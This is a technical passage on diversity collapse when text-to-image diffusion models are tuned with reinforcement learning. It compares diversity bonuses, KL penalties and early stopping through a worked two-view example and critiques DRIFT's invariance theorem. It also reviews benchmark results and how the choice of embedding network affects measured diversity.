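In the middle stage, the reward combines the preference score $r$ with an exploration term. Here $\hat x_t$ is the model's prediction of the finished image, and $\Delta_t$ is the change in how well that prediction matches the prompt, as measured by CLIP. The exploration term rewards large changes between predictions if the match improves and penalizes them if it gets worse. The late-stage reward keeps the prediction close to $x^{\text{pre}}$, the pretrained model's output for the same prompt. SGPO sets the boundaries between stages by checking when the signal-to-noise ratio and the prompt match stabilize.

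Yan and colleagues trained several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 until their aesthetic scores were close to 6. LPIPS, which measures visual difference between images, was 0.653 for SGPO, 0.601 for the method of Black and colleagues, and 0.646 for the untuned model. A separate ablation used PickScore as the reward. The Inception Score in the table is higher when a classifier recognises clear objects and finds many different kinds in the collection.

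| Stage rewards used | Aesthetic score | Inception Score | Hours to reach a PickScore of 22.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (final reward at every step) | 5.310 | 21.91 | 10.41 |
| Early | 5.353 | 22.04 | 9.27 |
| Middle | 5.732 | 22.61 | 8.95 |
| Early and middle | 5.765 | 23.49 | 6.81 |
| Middle and late | 5.730 | 22.19 | 7.69 |
| All three | 5.808 | 23.92 | 6.59 |

The stage rewards clearly speed up training, but the exploration term is unlikely to be the source of variety among images from the same prompt. It compares successive guesses at one image, never different images from that prompt, so a model that makes the same large changes for every seed would earn the full exploration reward. A more plausible explanation is that SGPO leaves the preference score out of the early steps, when the layout forms. Barceló and colleagues protect variety in much the same way by training only the later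 steps. The ablation cannot show which explanation is right, because the Inception Score measures variety across the whole collection, and a model could score well while producing the same image every time it is given the same prompt.

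## What a bonus and a KL penalty each make optimal

Training moves the model towards the mix of images that scores highest on its objective, however the system divides the credit. A diversity bonus and a KL penalty can both stop one view from dominating, but they generally make different mixes optimal.

The elephant example is enough to show the difference between a bonus and a KL penalty. Front views score 1.0 and side views score 0.9. All images of the same view are identical, and the distance between a front view and a side view is 1. Training can change only $w$, the share of front views.

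### The best mix with a diversity bonus

The average reward is $0.9 + 0.1w$. Two images drawn at random show different views with probability $2w(1-w)$, which is therefore also their expected distance. With a bonus of weight $L$ on the mean pairwise distance, training maximises

$$J(w) = 0.9 + 0.1w + 2L\,w(1-w)$$

The derivative is $0.1 + 2L(1-2w)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$w^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.1}{4L}$$

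with a cap at 1. At $L = 0.1$ the best mix has 75% front views. At $L = 0.05$ the formula reaches 1, so at that weight or below the optimum is still complete collapse.

If a model that draws only front views changes a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of them to side views, it loses $0.1\varepsilon$ in reward and gains about $2L\varepsilon$ from the bonus. The change therefore raises the total only when $2L$ is above 0.1, which is why there is a threshold. A bonus at or below the threshold can slow the loss of side views, but the optimal model still draws none.

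The threshold rises if the encoder puts the two views closer together. At a distance of 0.2, $L$ would have to exceed 0.25. These weights assume exact credit, and they roughly double in large groups if each image's bonus is its own average distance.

### The best mix with a KL penalty

Let $w_0$ be the reference model's share of front views. The exact solution for a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ then becomes

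$$\frac{w^*}{1-w^*} = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\; e^{0.1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of producing a front view by $e \approx 2.72$. This raises the share of front views from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%, depending on the reference model.

| Weight ($L$ or $\beta$) | Front views with bonus | With KL penalty, even reference | With KL penalty, reference at 90% |
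|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.961 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.937 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.909 |

The first two columns of results converge because the expected distance $2w(1-w)$ equals $\tfrac12 - 2(w-\tfrac12)^2$, and the KL divergence from an even split is approximately $2(w-\tfrac12)^2$ when $w$ is near one half. The bonus therefore acts much like a KL penalty towards an imaginary reference model that draws both views equally often. The real reference model's proportions don't appear in the bonus's formula.

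When their weights are small, a diversity bonus and a KL penalty have different optima. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives some probability to every option the reference model covers, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But in practice that probability can be far too small to matter.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this point by comparing any two outputs $a$ and $b$ at the optimum:

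$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

They give 0.001 as a common value of $\beta$. If front views earned 0.1 more reward than side views, and the reference model produced both equally often, the optimal model would produce $e^{100}$ front views for every side view, which is more than $10^{43}$. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues compare DRIFT with a KL-penalised model that uses the same $\beta$. If the reward gaps between views were close to 0.1, that model's variety would come more from unfinished training than from the penalty's optimum.

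GRPO can make the penalty even weaker. It divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but normally does not rescale the KL term, so the effective weight is $\beta$ multiplied by that standard deviation. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, a nominal weight of 0.04 is effectively 0.002.

### What the reference model's proportions decide

If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term in GX-Chen and colleagues' formula is zero, and the outputs keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model produces nine front views for every side view, the optimum has the same ratio. With a distance bonus of any positive weight, the optimum for equal rewards is an even split.

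When the better view is the rare one, $\beta$ determines which view is more common at the optimum. Suppose the reference model draws only 10% front views. The two views are equally common at the optimum when $\beta = 0.1/\log 9 \approx 0.046$. Front views make up only 23% at $\beta = 0.1$, but 94% at $\beta = 0.02$. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a small simulation with two high-reward modes. The formula predicted that the more common mode would change at $\beta = 0.132$, and in the trained model it did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

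Some researchers reverse the divergence, penalising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, because this "forward" version has a reputation for covering every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum has a different form:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. They argue that coverage depends more on the weight and the rewards than on the direction of the divergence. The elephants support this only partly. With an even reference and $\beta = 0.01$, the forward penalty keeps 4.8% side views and the usual one keeps 0.005%. Both figures are a long way from one half, but a user who asked for a hundred elephants would notice the difference.

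One of the paper's experiments suggests that the training process, as well as the optimum, can cause collapse. A language model with 3 billion parameters earned a reward of 1 for printing either "1" or "2" in the right format. At the optimum, the two answers would have kept their original ratio. But across several KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up with a single answer, usually "1", which the untrained model already favoured. The training process must have removed an answer that the optimum would have kept, which fits the self-reinforcing lead that Barzdukas and colleagues found under ordinary gradient ascent.

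GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good outputs become equally likely. It picks an anchor $z$, the output above a quality threshold that the reference model is most likely to produce, and gives every other output $y$ above the threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

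If the reference model draws 90% front views and $\beta$ is 0.1, a side view's reward rises from 0.9 to $1 + 0.1\log 9 \approx 1.22$, and the optimal policy draws each view exactly half the time. This calculation uses no encoder or distance. In a test on open-ended chat requests, MARA with the forward penalty produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, though a measure based on embeddings showed no gain. The paper's experiments cover language and chemistry models. For an image generator, MARA would need the probability of a finished picture under the reference model, which nobody can compute exactly.

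Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. They divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final shares proportional to the rewards. In the elephant example, 53% of the images would show the front and 47% the side.

### Choosing between them, or using both

The reference model's proportions are sometimes worth keeping because they include very few smears. If the example also includes a third kind of image, a smear that scores 0.5 and lies at distance 1 from both views, the bonus makes some smears optimal once $L$ exceeds 0.45. At $L = 1$, smears make up 18% of the output. With a KL penalty of any weight, the lowest-scoring kind of image never exceeds its share in the reference model.

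The bonus is a better choice than the KL penalty when the reference model's proportions are the problem, as when FLUX.1-dev generates too few men for neutral prompts. It is also better when the reference model has little variety to preserve, provided the missing views still appear in training often enough to earn the bonus.

With both terms, the optimum satisfies

$$0.1 + 2L(1-2w) = \beta\left(\log\frac{w}{1-w} - \log\frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\right)$$

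This has one solution, because the left side falls as $w$ rises and the right side grows. The table sets both weights to 0.1.

| Reference model's front views | KL penalty alone | Bonus alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 75% | 35% |
| 50% | 73% | 75% | 62% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% | 86% |

With a lopsided reference model, combining the bonus and the penalty gives a compromise between the two. With an even one, both terms push towards an even split, and together they get closer to it than either does alone. The penalty also limits the share of smears. If smears make up 1% of the reference model's output and the two elephant views share the rest equally, adding a penalty of 0.1 to the bonus of weight 1 cuts the optimal share of smears from 18% to about 10%.

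### DRIFT's invariance theorem

In the elephant example, a bonus of weight 0.1 moves the optimum from 100% front views to 75%. This contradicts the theorem that Liu and colleagues give for DRIFT, which states that, for any constant weight, a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it.

The theorem adapts a classical result about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of how badly chosen rewards backfire. In an experiment with a simulated bicycle, the learner received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

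Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$, and each step from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor for later rewards. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), riding in a full circle earns nothing overall, because the rider loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

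DRIFT's potential is $d$, an image's average distance from its siblings. Over the $T$ steps from noise to picture, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\, d(x_{T-t-1}) - d(x_{T-t})\big] = \gamma^T d(x_0) - d(x_T)$$

Liu and colleagues take the diversity of the initial noise, $d(x_T)$, to be zero, which leaves $\gamma^T d(x_0)$. They count this as an advantage because it avoids measuring distances between half-finished images. But it also means the shaping amounts to an ordinary bonus for the finished image.

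Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why such a leftover matters in tasks that end. The starting potential is harmless because no action affects it, but actions determine the final state and therefore its potential. In his example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, their shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the learner chooses the ending whose original reward is 0.

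The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Strictly, a constant would be enough, since *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the leftover term not depend on actions. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), which Liu and colleagues cite for their scheme, also calls for zero, even when an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, as denoising does.

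The proof in the appendix to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* follows the classical argument but doesn't treat the last step separately. It subtracts $\lambda d(s)$ from the value of each state, where $\lambda$ is the bonus weight, and shows that the equations relating one step to the next still hold. A finished image has no steps left, so its remaining value is zero with or without shaping. The proof's equations would hold there only if this value were $-\lambda d(x_0)$, but DRIFT doesn't subtract the bonus after the last step.

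In the two-view example without a bonus, the only optimal policy is to draw front views every time. Let $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and suppose all the siblings are front views. Another front view earns 1.0, but a side view earns $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$. Drawing only front views is therefore no longer optimal, so the theorem does not hold with this bonus.

The theorem also assumes that $d$ depends only on the state, meaning the current array, the prompt and the step number. But $d$ depends on an image's siblings too. The same front view has an average distance of 0.1 from its siblings if 90% of them are front views, and 0.9 if only 10% are. This second gap looks easier to repair, because *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, although its method has to cancel the leftover term at the last step.

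Cancelling that term would leave DRIFT's bonus with no effect on training. GRPO gives each step the total reward for the whole image, and with zero potential at both ends, the shaping rewards add up to zero for every image.

### Why the method can work without the theorem

Preventing collapse requires changing the optimum, because the ordinary reward alone is highest at complete collapse. A bonus that left the optimum unchanged could only delay collapse. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) openly makes a similar trade, keeping nonzero final potentials because they affect learning more strongly and giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

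DRIFT normalises quality and diversity separately, and how far it moves the optimum depends on this. In large groups where all images of a view get the same score, the front view's normalised quality advantage exceeds the side view's by $1/\sqrt{w(1-w)}$. When front views are in the majority, the normalised diversity advantage favours side views by the same amount. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it cancels half of the pull towards front views, so side views still disappear, but at half the speed.

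Noise in the scores changes this outcome. If scores vary within each view with standard deviation $s$, normalisation shrinks the quality gap but not the diversity gap. For a reward gap $\Delta$ and $\lambda$ below 1, the two balance when

$$w(1-w) = \frac{\lambda^2 s^2}{(1-\lambda^2)\,\Delta^2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, training settles at 99% front views for $s = 0.02$ and at 91% for $s = 0.05$. When $s$ is about 0.087 or more, the right side is at least 1/4, the largest value that $w(1-w)$ can take, and training settles at an even split. Real scores vary among images of one view, so DRIFT probably moves the optimum, by an amount that depends on both the scorer and $\lambda$. Even where DRIFT only slows the loss of side views, it gives the model more time to learn to draw them well.

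The theorem's claim about "any constant" weight is therefore unsafe to follow in practice. With a plain sum of reward and bonus, the 75% mix at $L = 0.1$ has an average reward of 0.975 instead of 1.0, and a very large weight would lower it to 0.95. If lower-scoring images such as smears are available, the average could fall much further.

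## Bonuses, KL penalties and early stopping compared at equal reward

A diversity bonus often sacrifices some reward for diversity, but so does stopping ordinary training earlier. Plotting the average reward and diversity of each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from an ordinary run gives a curve from the pretrained model, which has low reward and high diversity, to the collapsed model. A developer can choose any point on this curve after a single run. A bonus or a KL penalty is therefore worth using only if it reaches a point above the curve, with more diversity at the same reward or more reward at the same diversity.

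### What ordinary training gives for free

The example of the two-view elephants, starting from an even split, shows how variety falls as reward rises. Once training has achieved a fraction $g$ of the possible gain in reward, the share of front views is $(1+g)/2$, and the expected distance between two images is $1-g^2$ times its starting value. Stopping at 50% of the gain keeps 75% of the variety, and stopping at 90% keeps 19%. A method that only slowed training would therefore appear to prevent collapse if its final model were compared with the final model of an ordinary run.

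No method can beat the curve in this example, because the share of front views determines both the reward and the variety. A bonus, a KL penalty and early stopping only select different points on it. A bonus can beat the curve when two views are equally good. Suppose rear views score 1.0, the same as front views, and the pretrained model draws 60% front, 10% rear and 30% side views. Under the replicator equation, ordinary training removes the side views and keeps six front views for every rear view, which leaves an expected distance of 0.24. A small bonus makes front and rear views equally common, which raises the distance to 0.50 at the same reward of 1.0. A KL penalty cannot do this at any weight, because it preserves the ratio between equally good views. A bonus can also beat the curve by keeping a rare view in the samples until the model learns to draw it well.

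Many papers report only final models, which leaves the curve between them unknown. A simple trick supplies a minimum. For each new image, a developer could choose at random between the fully tuned model, with probability $p$, and the pretrained one. The average reward then lies on a straight line between the two models' rewards. If $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the mean squared distances between images from the pretrained and the tuned model, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are their average embeddings, the mixture has

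$$D = (1-p)D_0 + pD_1 + 2p(1-p)\lVert m_0 - m_1 \rVert^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the mixture's diversity is on or above the straight line between the two models. The same holds for cosine distance, which is half the squared distance when embeddings have length 1. The mixture is not an ideal product because some of its images have only pretrained quality, but a tuned model below this line is no better than the mixture on average reward and diversity.

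Some published models do fall below the line. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score with several methods. The pretrained model scored 5.83 with a diversity of 35.9, and the most aggressive method reached 10.21 with a diversity of 6.4. Mixing those two models to an average score of 7.73 would give a diversity of at least 23.1. DAG-DB, which is meant to sample images in proportion to their reward, had a diversity of only 15.9 at that score. The paper's proposed method reached 7.90 with a diversity of 29.7, well above the line's 22.0. The researchers also plotted a checkpoint from every fifth update of each run, which amounts to a test against early stopping, and their method did better. None of the methods used a set-level bonus.

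A KL penalty can fail the test too. The logarithm of the Vendi score obeys a similar mixing rule. In the FLUX.1-dev experiments of Tan and colleagues, a mixture of about two fifths unpenalised-model images and three fifths pretrained-model images should match the penalised model's PickScore and have a Vendi score of roughly 4, while the penalised model's is 3.64. If quality is measured by ImageReward instead, the penalised model does slightly better than such a mixture.

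### GARDO: comparisons after equal training

He et al. compared their method with ordinary training and with a KL penalty, each after 2,000 steps on the object task and 600 on the text task. The preference score is again HPSv3.

| Training | Object score | Diversity | Preference score | Text accuracy | Diversity | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 | 0.58 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
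| No penalty | 0.95 | 15.60 | 6.73 | 0.93 | 18.15 | 8.11 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 21.73 | 10.17 | 0.86 | 21.32 | 9.89 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 | 0.91 | 19.89 | 9.22 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 | 0.92 | 21.60 | 9.75 |

On the object task, three of the tuned models score 0.95, so they can be compared directly. GARDO's selective KL penalty alone prevented 70% of the diversity loss, and adding the diversity term raised diversity to 24.95, above the pretrained model's 21.84. Stopping an ordinary run early is unlikely to match that at any reward, because the run starts at the pretrained model's diversity and loses it as training proceeds. On the text task, the full method prevented 93% of the loss, compared with 47% without the diversity term. Part of the term's effect may come from smaller updates, since it also shrinks the advantages of good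 images.

After 1,400 steps on the text task, GARDO had kept most of its diversity, with a score of 21.03. Its accuracy had risen to 0.96, higher than ordinary training had reached at 600 steps.

The ordinary KL penalty is harder to judge because its rewards are lower, at 0.81 on objects and 0.86 on text, and the benchmark includes no unpenalised checkpoints with those scores. The mixing line gives minimum diversities of 18.3 for objects and 18.9 for text. The penalised models are well above these minimums, at 21.73 and 21.32, but real unpenalised checkpoints might be too.

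The KL-penalised models also have the best preference scores on both tasks. Someone who cares more about general image quality than about a few extra points of object accuracy could reasonably prefer them to GARDO.

### DRIFT: comparisons at equal reward

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues come closer to the comparison needed to assess early stopping. They saved checkpoints throughout each run and matched them between methods. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore, which they rescaled to a 0–1 range. Both diversity measures are mean squared distances between images from the same prompt.

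| Training | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 0.213 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.741 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.854 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.913 |

The paper reports its diversity gains at matched reward and its reward gains at matched diversity, so each tuned model's row seems to combine two checkpoints from the same run. If so, the GRPO row gives the diversity of ordinary training stopped at the same reward as DRIFT, and DRIFT keeps more diversity than early stopping does at that reward. Ordinary training had by then lost 0.271 of the pretrained model's DreamSim diversity. DRIFT prevented about 34% of that loss, GARDO 25%, DiverseGRPO 23% and the KL penalty 9%.

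DRIFT's advantage could also come from its image selection or prompt noise. The full ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds combinations of the three parts, with gains measured against GRPO:

| Parts used | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | +50% | +29% | +55% |
| Image selection | +24% | +29% | +46% |
| Prompt noise | +9% | +15% | +11% |
| Selection and noise | +30% | +31% | +40% |
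| All three | +84% | +87% | +127% |

The bonus substantially increases diversity with or without image selection and noise. Adding it to both raises DreamSim diversity by a further 41% and CLIP diversity by 43%. Image selection alone matches the bonus on CLIP diversity, although it does not reward variety. Its effect does not come from generating more images, because when both versions generated 16 candidates per prompt, training on eight closely related ones gave 24% more DreamSim diversity than training on all 16.

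In the main benchmark, the DRIFT model for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore evidently used only the bonus, without selection or noise. Its gains over GRPO on reward and all four diversity measures are exactly the percentages that the ablation gives for the bonus alone. The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium come from the same study of the bonus, so they probably also leave out selection and noise, but no ablation on that model confirms this.

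The ranking of methods is less stable than it appears from the benchmark. With HPSv2 as the reward, GARDO and DiverseGRPO beat the KL penalty by only 1% to 2% in DreamSim diversity, while DRIFT beat it by 11%. On a larger set of 200 prompts with PickScore, DRIFT's lead over GARDO shrank from 6% to 2%. The GFlowNet method from 2024, which has no diversity bonus, came within 3% of DRIFT on those prompts, though with HPSv2 its images were less varied than those from ordinary GRPO. The settings list a single random seed, so the small error margins in the paper probably measure variation across repeated evaluations, and results from a second training run could differ by more.

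### DiverseGRPO: a baseline without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues report in *DiverseGRPO* that their method increases diversity at matched quality. The baseline is Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty.

| Generator and training reward | DreamSim diversity, baseline | DreamSim diversity, DiverseGRPO | PickScore, baseline | PickScore, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.1278 | 0.1517 | 0.8809 | 0.8837 |
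| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.1382 | 0.1575 | 0.8750 | 0.8779 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.1625 | 0.1851 | 0.8445 | 0.8462 |

Diversity rises by 14% to 19%, and PickScore also rises slightly, so a lower reward cannot explain the gain. In the HPSv3 experiment, though, rewards can be compared only through PickScore and other scorers, because the benchmark results don't include HPSv3.

These gains come from the bonus and the early-step constraint together, although a considerable share comes from the bonus, according to the ablation. The paper does not establish how the combination compares with an ordinary KL penalty.

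The DRIFT benchmark partly fills this gap. In its tests, DiverseGRPO had 10% more DreamSim diversity than the KL-penalised model and 17% more than plain GRPO. The 17% is close to the 19% measured in the DiverseGRPO paper with the same generator and reward. Only such ratios can be compared between the two papers. The raw values for plain GRPO are 0.128 in one and 0.376 in the other, because the prompts differ and the DRIFT benchmark squares the distances.

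### An outside test of GARDO

*Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares GARDO with a new method, Uni-TMPO, on FLUX.1-dev. Uni-TMPO turns the rewards in a group into target probabilities, so that images with equal rewards get equal targets, and trains the model to match them. It has no diversity bonus. All methods used the same prompts, group size and number of generated images. The diversity measure is based on cosine distances between DINOv2 embeddings.

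| Training | Object score | Diversity | Text accuracy | Diversity | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 0.211 | 0.591 | 0.215 | 22.60 | 0.214 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.946 | 0.198 | 0.944 | 0.211 | 24.23 | 0.212 |
| GARDO | 0.926 | 0.235 | 0.934 | 0.231 | 23.98 | 0.209 |
| Uni-TMPO | 0.954 | 0.248 | 0.951 | 0.235 | 24.30 | 0.258 |

On the object task, GARDO again made the model more varied than it was before tuning, and it did the same on the text task. Its task scores were one or two points lower than Flow-GRPO's, whereas its developers had reported almost no loss. With PickScore, it had a lower reward and slightly less diversity than Flow-GRPO, which puts it just below the mixing line. However, GARDO did better there on a second measure, which detects near-duplicates, scoring −0.057 compared with Flow-GRPO's −0.104 (higher is better).

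GARDO's benefit seems to depend on the task. Its developers measured 60% more diversity on objects and 19% more on text than with ordinary training, while Ma and colleagues measured gains of 19% and 9%. For PickScore, the DRIFT benchmark showed an 18% gain in diversity on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and Ma and colleagues found a 1% loss on FLUX.1-dev. Many different images can get full marks on a test of object counts, so images can vary without lowering the reward. PickScore gives nearly every image a different score, so keeping less popular kinds of image usually lowers the reward.

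Uni-TMPO had the highest task score and diversity on all three tasks. If other groups confirm this, changing how training uses per-image rewards may work better than adding a diversity bonus. However, Ma and colleagues were testing their own method, which also changes how the training images are generated.

Their baseline raises a further doubt, because ordinary training with Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 22.60 to 24.23 and reduced diversity by only 1%. Tan and colleagues tuned the same generator to almost the same PickScore (0.243 on a scale a hundred times smaller), and its Vendi score fell by 45%. The two groups used different prompts and measures, and their training settings may also have differed. A remedy that looks unnecessary in the first set-up could still help in the second.

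### How fairly researchers chose the KL weight

A KL penalty has a different trade-off at every weight, so a test at one weight gives a single point, which may be a poor one. The available comparisons differ widely in this respect:

| Comparison | KL weights tried | Diversity bonuses tested | What the comparison holds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena and colleagues | Eight, from 0.1 to 50 | None | Nothing; it plots whole curves |
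| *GARDO* | 0.01 | Its own | Training steps |
| *Beyond the Dirac Delta* | 0.001 | Its own and two others | Reward or diversity |
| *DiverseGRPO* | None | Its own | Approximate quality |

Only Jena and colleagues tuned the KL weight thoroughly, and they didn't test a bonus. The DRIFT benchmark, which matches rewards properly, used a KL weight a tenth of GARDO's. Its KL-penalised model lost almost as much variety as the unpenalised one, so a heavier penalty might have done better in the comparison. He and colleagues tried weights of 0.01 and 0.04 in a counting test but didn't report diversity for that test.

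Borrowing a weight from earlier work doesn't solve the problem. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* found that its training method needed a lower weight than Flow-GRPO for the best trade-off, although the two methods' trade-offs were otherwise similar.

A well-chosen KL penalty need not lower the reward. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.001 improved the final object score of a FLUX.2 model trained on four rewards at once, because it curbed early exploitation of the easier rewards. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) compared released Flow-GRPO models trained with and without the penalty. The score for the prompt "a white sandwich" started at 0.28, fell to 0.03 without the penalty and rose to 0.84 with it.

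The bonus benchmarks omit two other alternatives that take little compute. All three bonus methods used LoRA adapters, so their developers could have scaled the adapter from an ordinary run to draw a second curve without any more training. Jena and colleagues found that scaling did about as well as a KL penalty on FID but had low recall, especially on Stable Diffusion XL. Their own method, which blends in the pretrained model's predictions during the early steps, beat both, but nobody has compared it with a bonus in these benchmarks. The DRIFT experiments did test one shortcut, adding noise to the prompts only after training, and it gave no noticeable gain.

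### What each option costs

A bonus adds little computation. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, an iteration of GARDO took 2% to 3% longer than one of Flow-GRPO, for example 165.1 seconds instead of 160.8 on the object task. DRIFT's image selection adds more, with the extra candidates lengthening each epoch by 28%, from 401 to 513 seconds. Uni-TMPO took 37% to 43% less time per iteration than Flow-GRPO, mainly because images in a group share some of their denoising steps.

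Choosing the settings can take far more compute than running the method once. Jena and colleagues tried eight KL weights, which took 256 GPU-hours for each combination of generator and reward, or 1,024 for all four. A bonus also has a weight to choose, and often a distance cap or a number of clusters. Comparing a carefully tuned bonus with a KL penalty at one borrowed weight gives the bonus an advantage unrelated to its design.

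The main extra work in early stopping is evaluating the checkpoints. The DRIFT evaluation used 1,600 images per model, about as many as ordinary training generates in six epochs. A smaller sample would be enough to discard the clearly collapsed checkpoints. Blending in the pretrained model's predictions needs no further training either, but it runs two networks at most of the denoising steps, so each image takes up to twice as much compute to generate.

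## Which image features the distance should be measured in

How diverse a model's images appear can depend on which network computes the distances between them. When Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, a KL penalty raised DreamSim diversity by 9% but left CLIP diversity unchanged. The choice of network matters even more in training, because a diversity bonus can reward only the differences that its embedding captures.

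### Four changes to one picture

A picture of a brown terrier standing side-on could be changed in four ways: giving the dog black fur, mirroring the image, showing the dog from above, or replacing it with a poodle in the same pose. How far apart an embedding places these five pictures depends largely on what its developers trained the network to do.

Inception learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. More than 100 of these are dog breeds, so its features should place a picture of a poodle far from one of a terrier. A terrier keeps the same label if it is black, mirrored or photographed from above, so training put little pressure on the network to keep those pictures apart. Only three of the classes are kinds of people, which makes Inception a doubtful choice for comparing pictures of dentists.

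CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from the web. Captions often name a dog's breed and sometimes its colour. They mention the camera angle less often and almost never mention which way the dog faces.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels or captions. In training, they learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture and to give similar embeddings to versions of the same picture with different crops, colours and orientations. The black and mirrored terriers should therefore stay close to the original. No crop or colour change turns a side view into an overhead view, so the overhead picture should be further away.

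DreamSim combines embeddings from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), and adjusts the combination to agree with people's judgments of which of two pictures looks more like a third. Colour, viewpoint and breed can all affect these judgments.

LPIPS draws on human judgments, mostly of small patches with distortions such as blur. It compares two pictures position by position, so a mirrored picture of a terrier differs greatly from the original because the head is where the tail was. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how well generators depict different cultures, uses LPIPS to measure how much local features vary between seeds.

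The generator's compressed arrays, called VAE latents, keep the information a decoder uses to rebuild the pixels. Two pictures with nearly equal latents are near-duplicates, but a large distance may reflect only a shift in position or colour. Copy-detection networks are built to recognise altered copies of a picture, so such edits have little effect on their features. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) uses one such network, SSCD, to measure similarity among pictures generated from the same prompt.

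The table gives each variant's expected distance from the original, based on how the networks were trained. Nobody seems to have published measurements for such pairs.

| Features | Black fur | Mirror image | From above | Poodle, same pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | little | little | some | much |
| CLIP | some | little | some | much |
| DINOv2, DINOv3 | little | little | much | much |
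| DreamSim | some | little | much | much |
| LPIPS | some | much | much | some |
| VAE latents | much | much | much | some |
| Breed classifier | none | none | none | much |

Face-recognition networks have no row because a detector for human faces would normally find nothing to compare in these pictures.

If a model draws every dog from the same angle, a diversity bonus most needs to reward a change of viewpoint, such as an overhead view. DINO or DreamSim features should do this while giving little reward for a mirror image. With Inception or CLIP features, the bonus would probably be larger for a change of breed than for a change of viewpoint, so it could wrongly reward a poodle when the prompt asked for a terrier.

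### How far the measures agree on real models

A severe collapse of diversity shows up in very different image features. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiments, ordinary tuning without a penalty cut the average squared distance by 49% in DreamSim features and by 59% in CLIP features.

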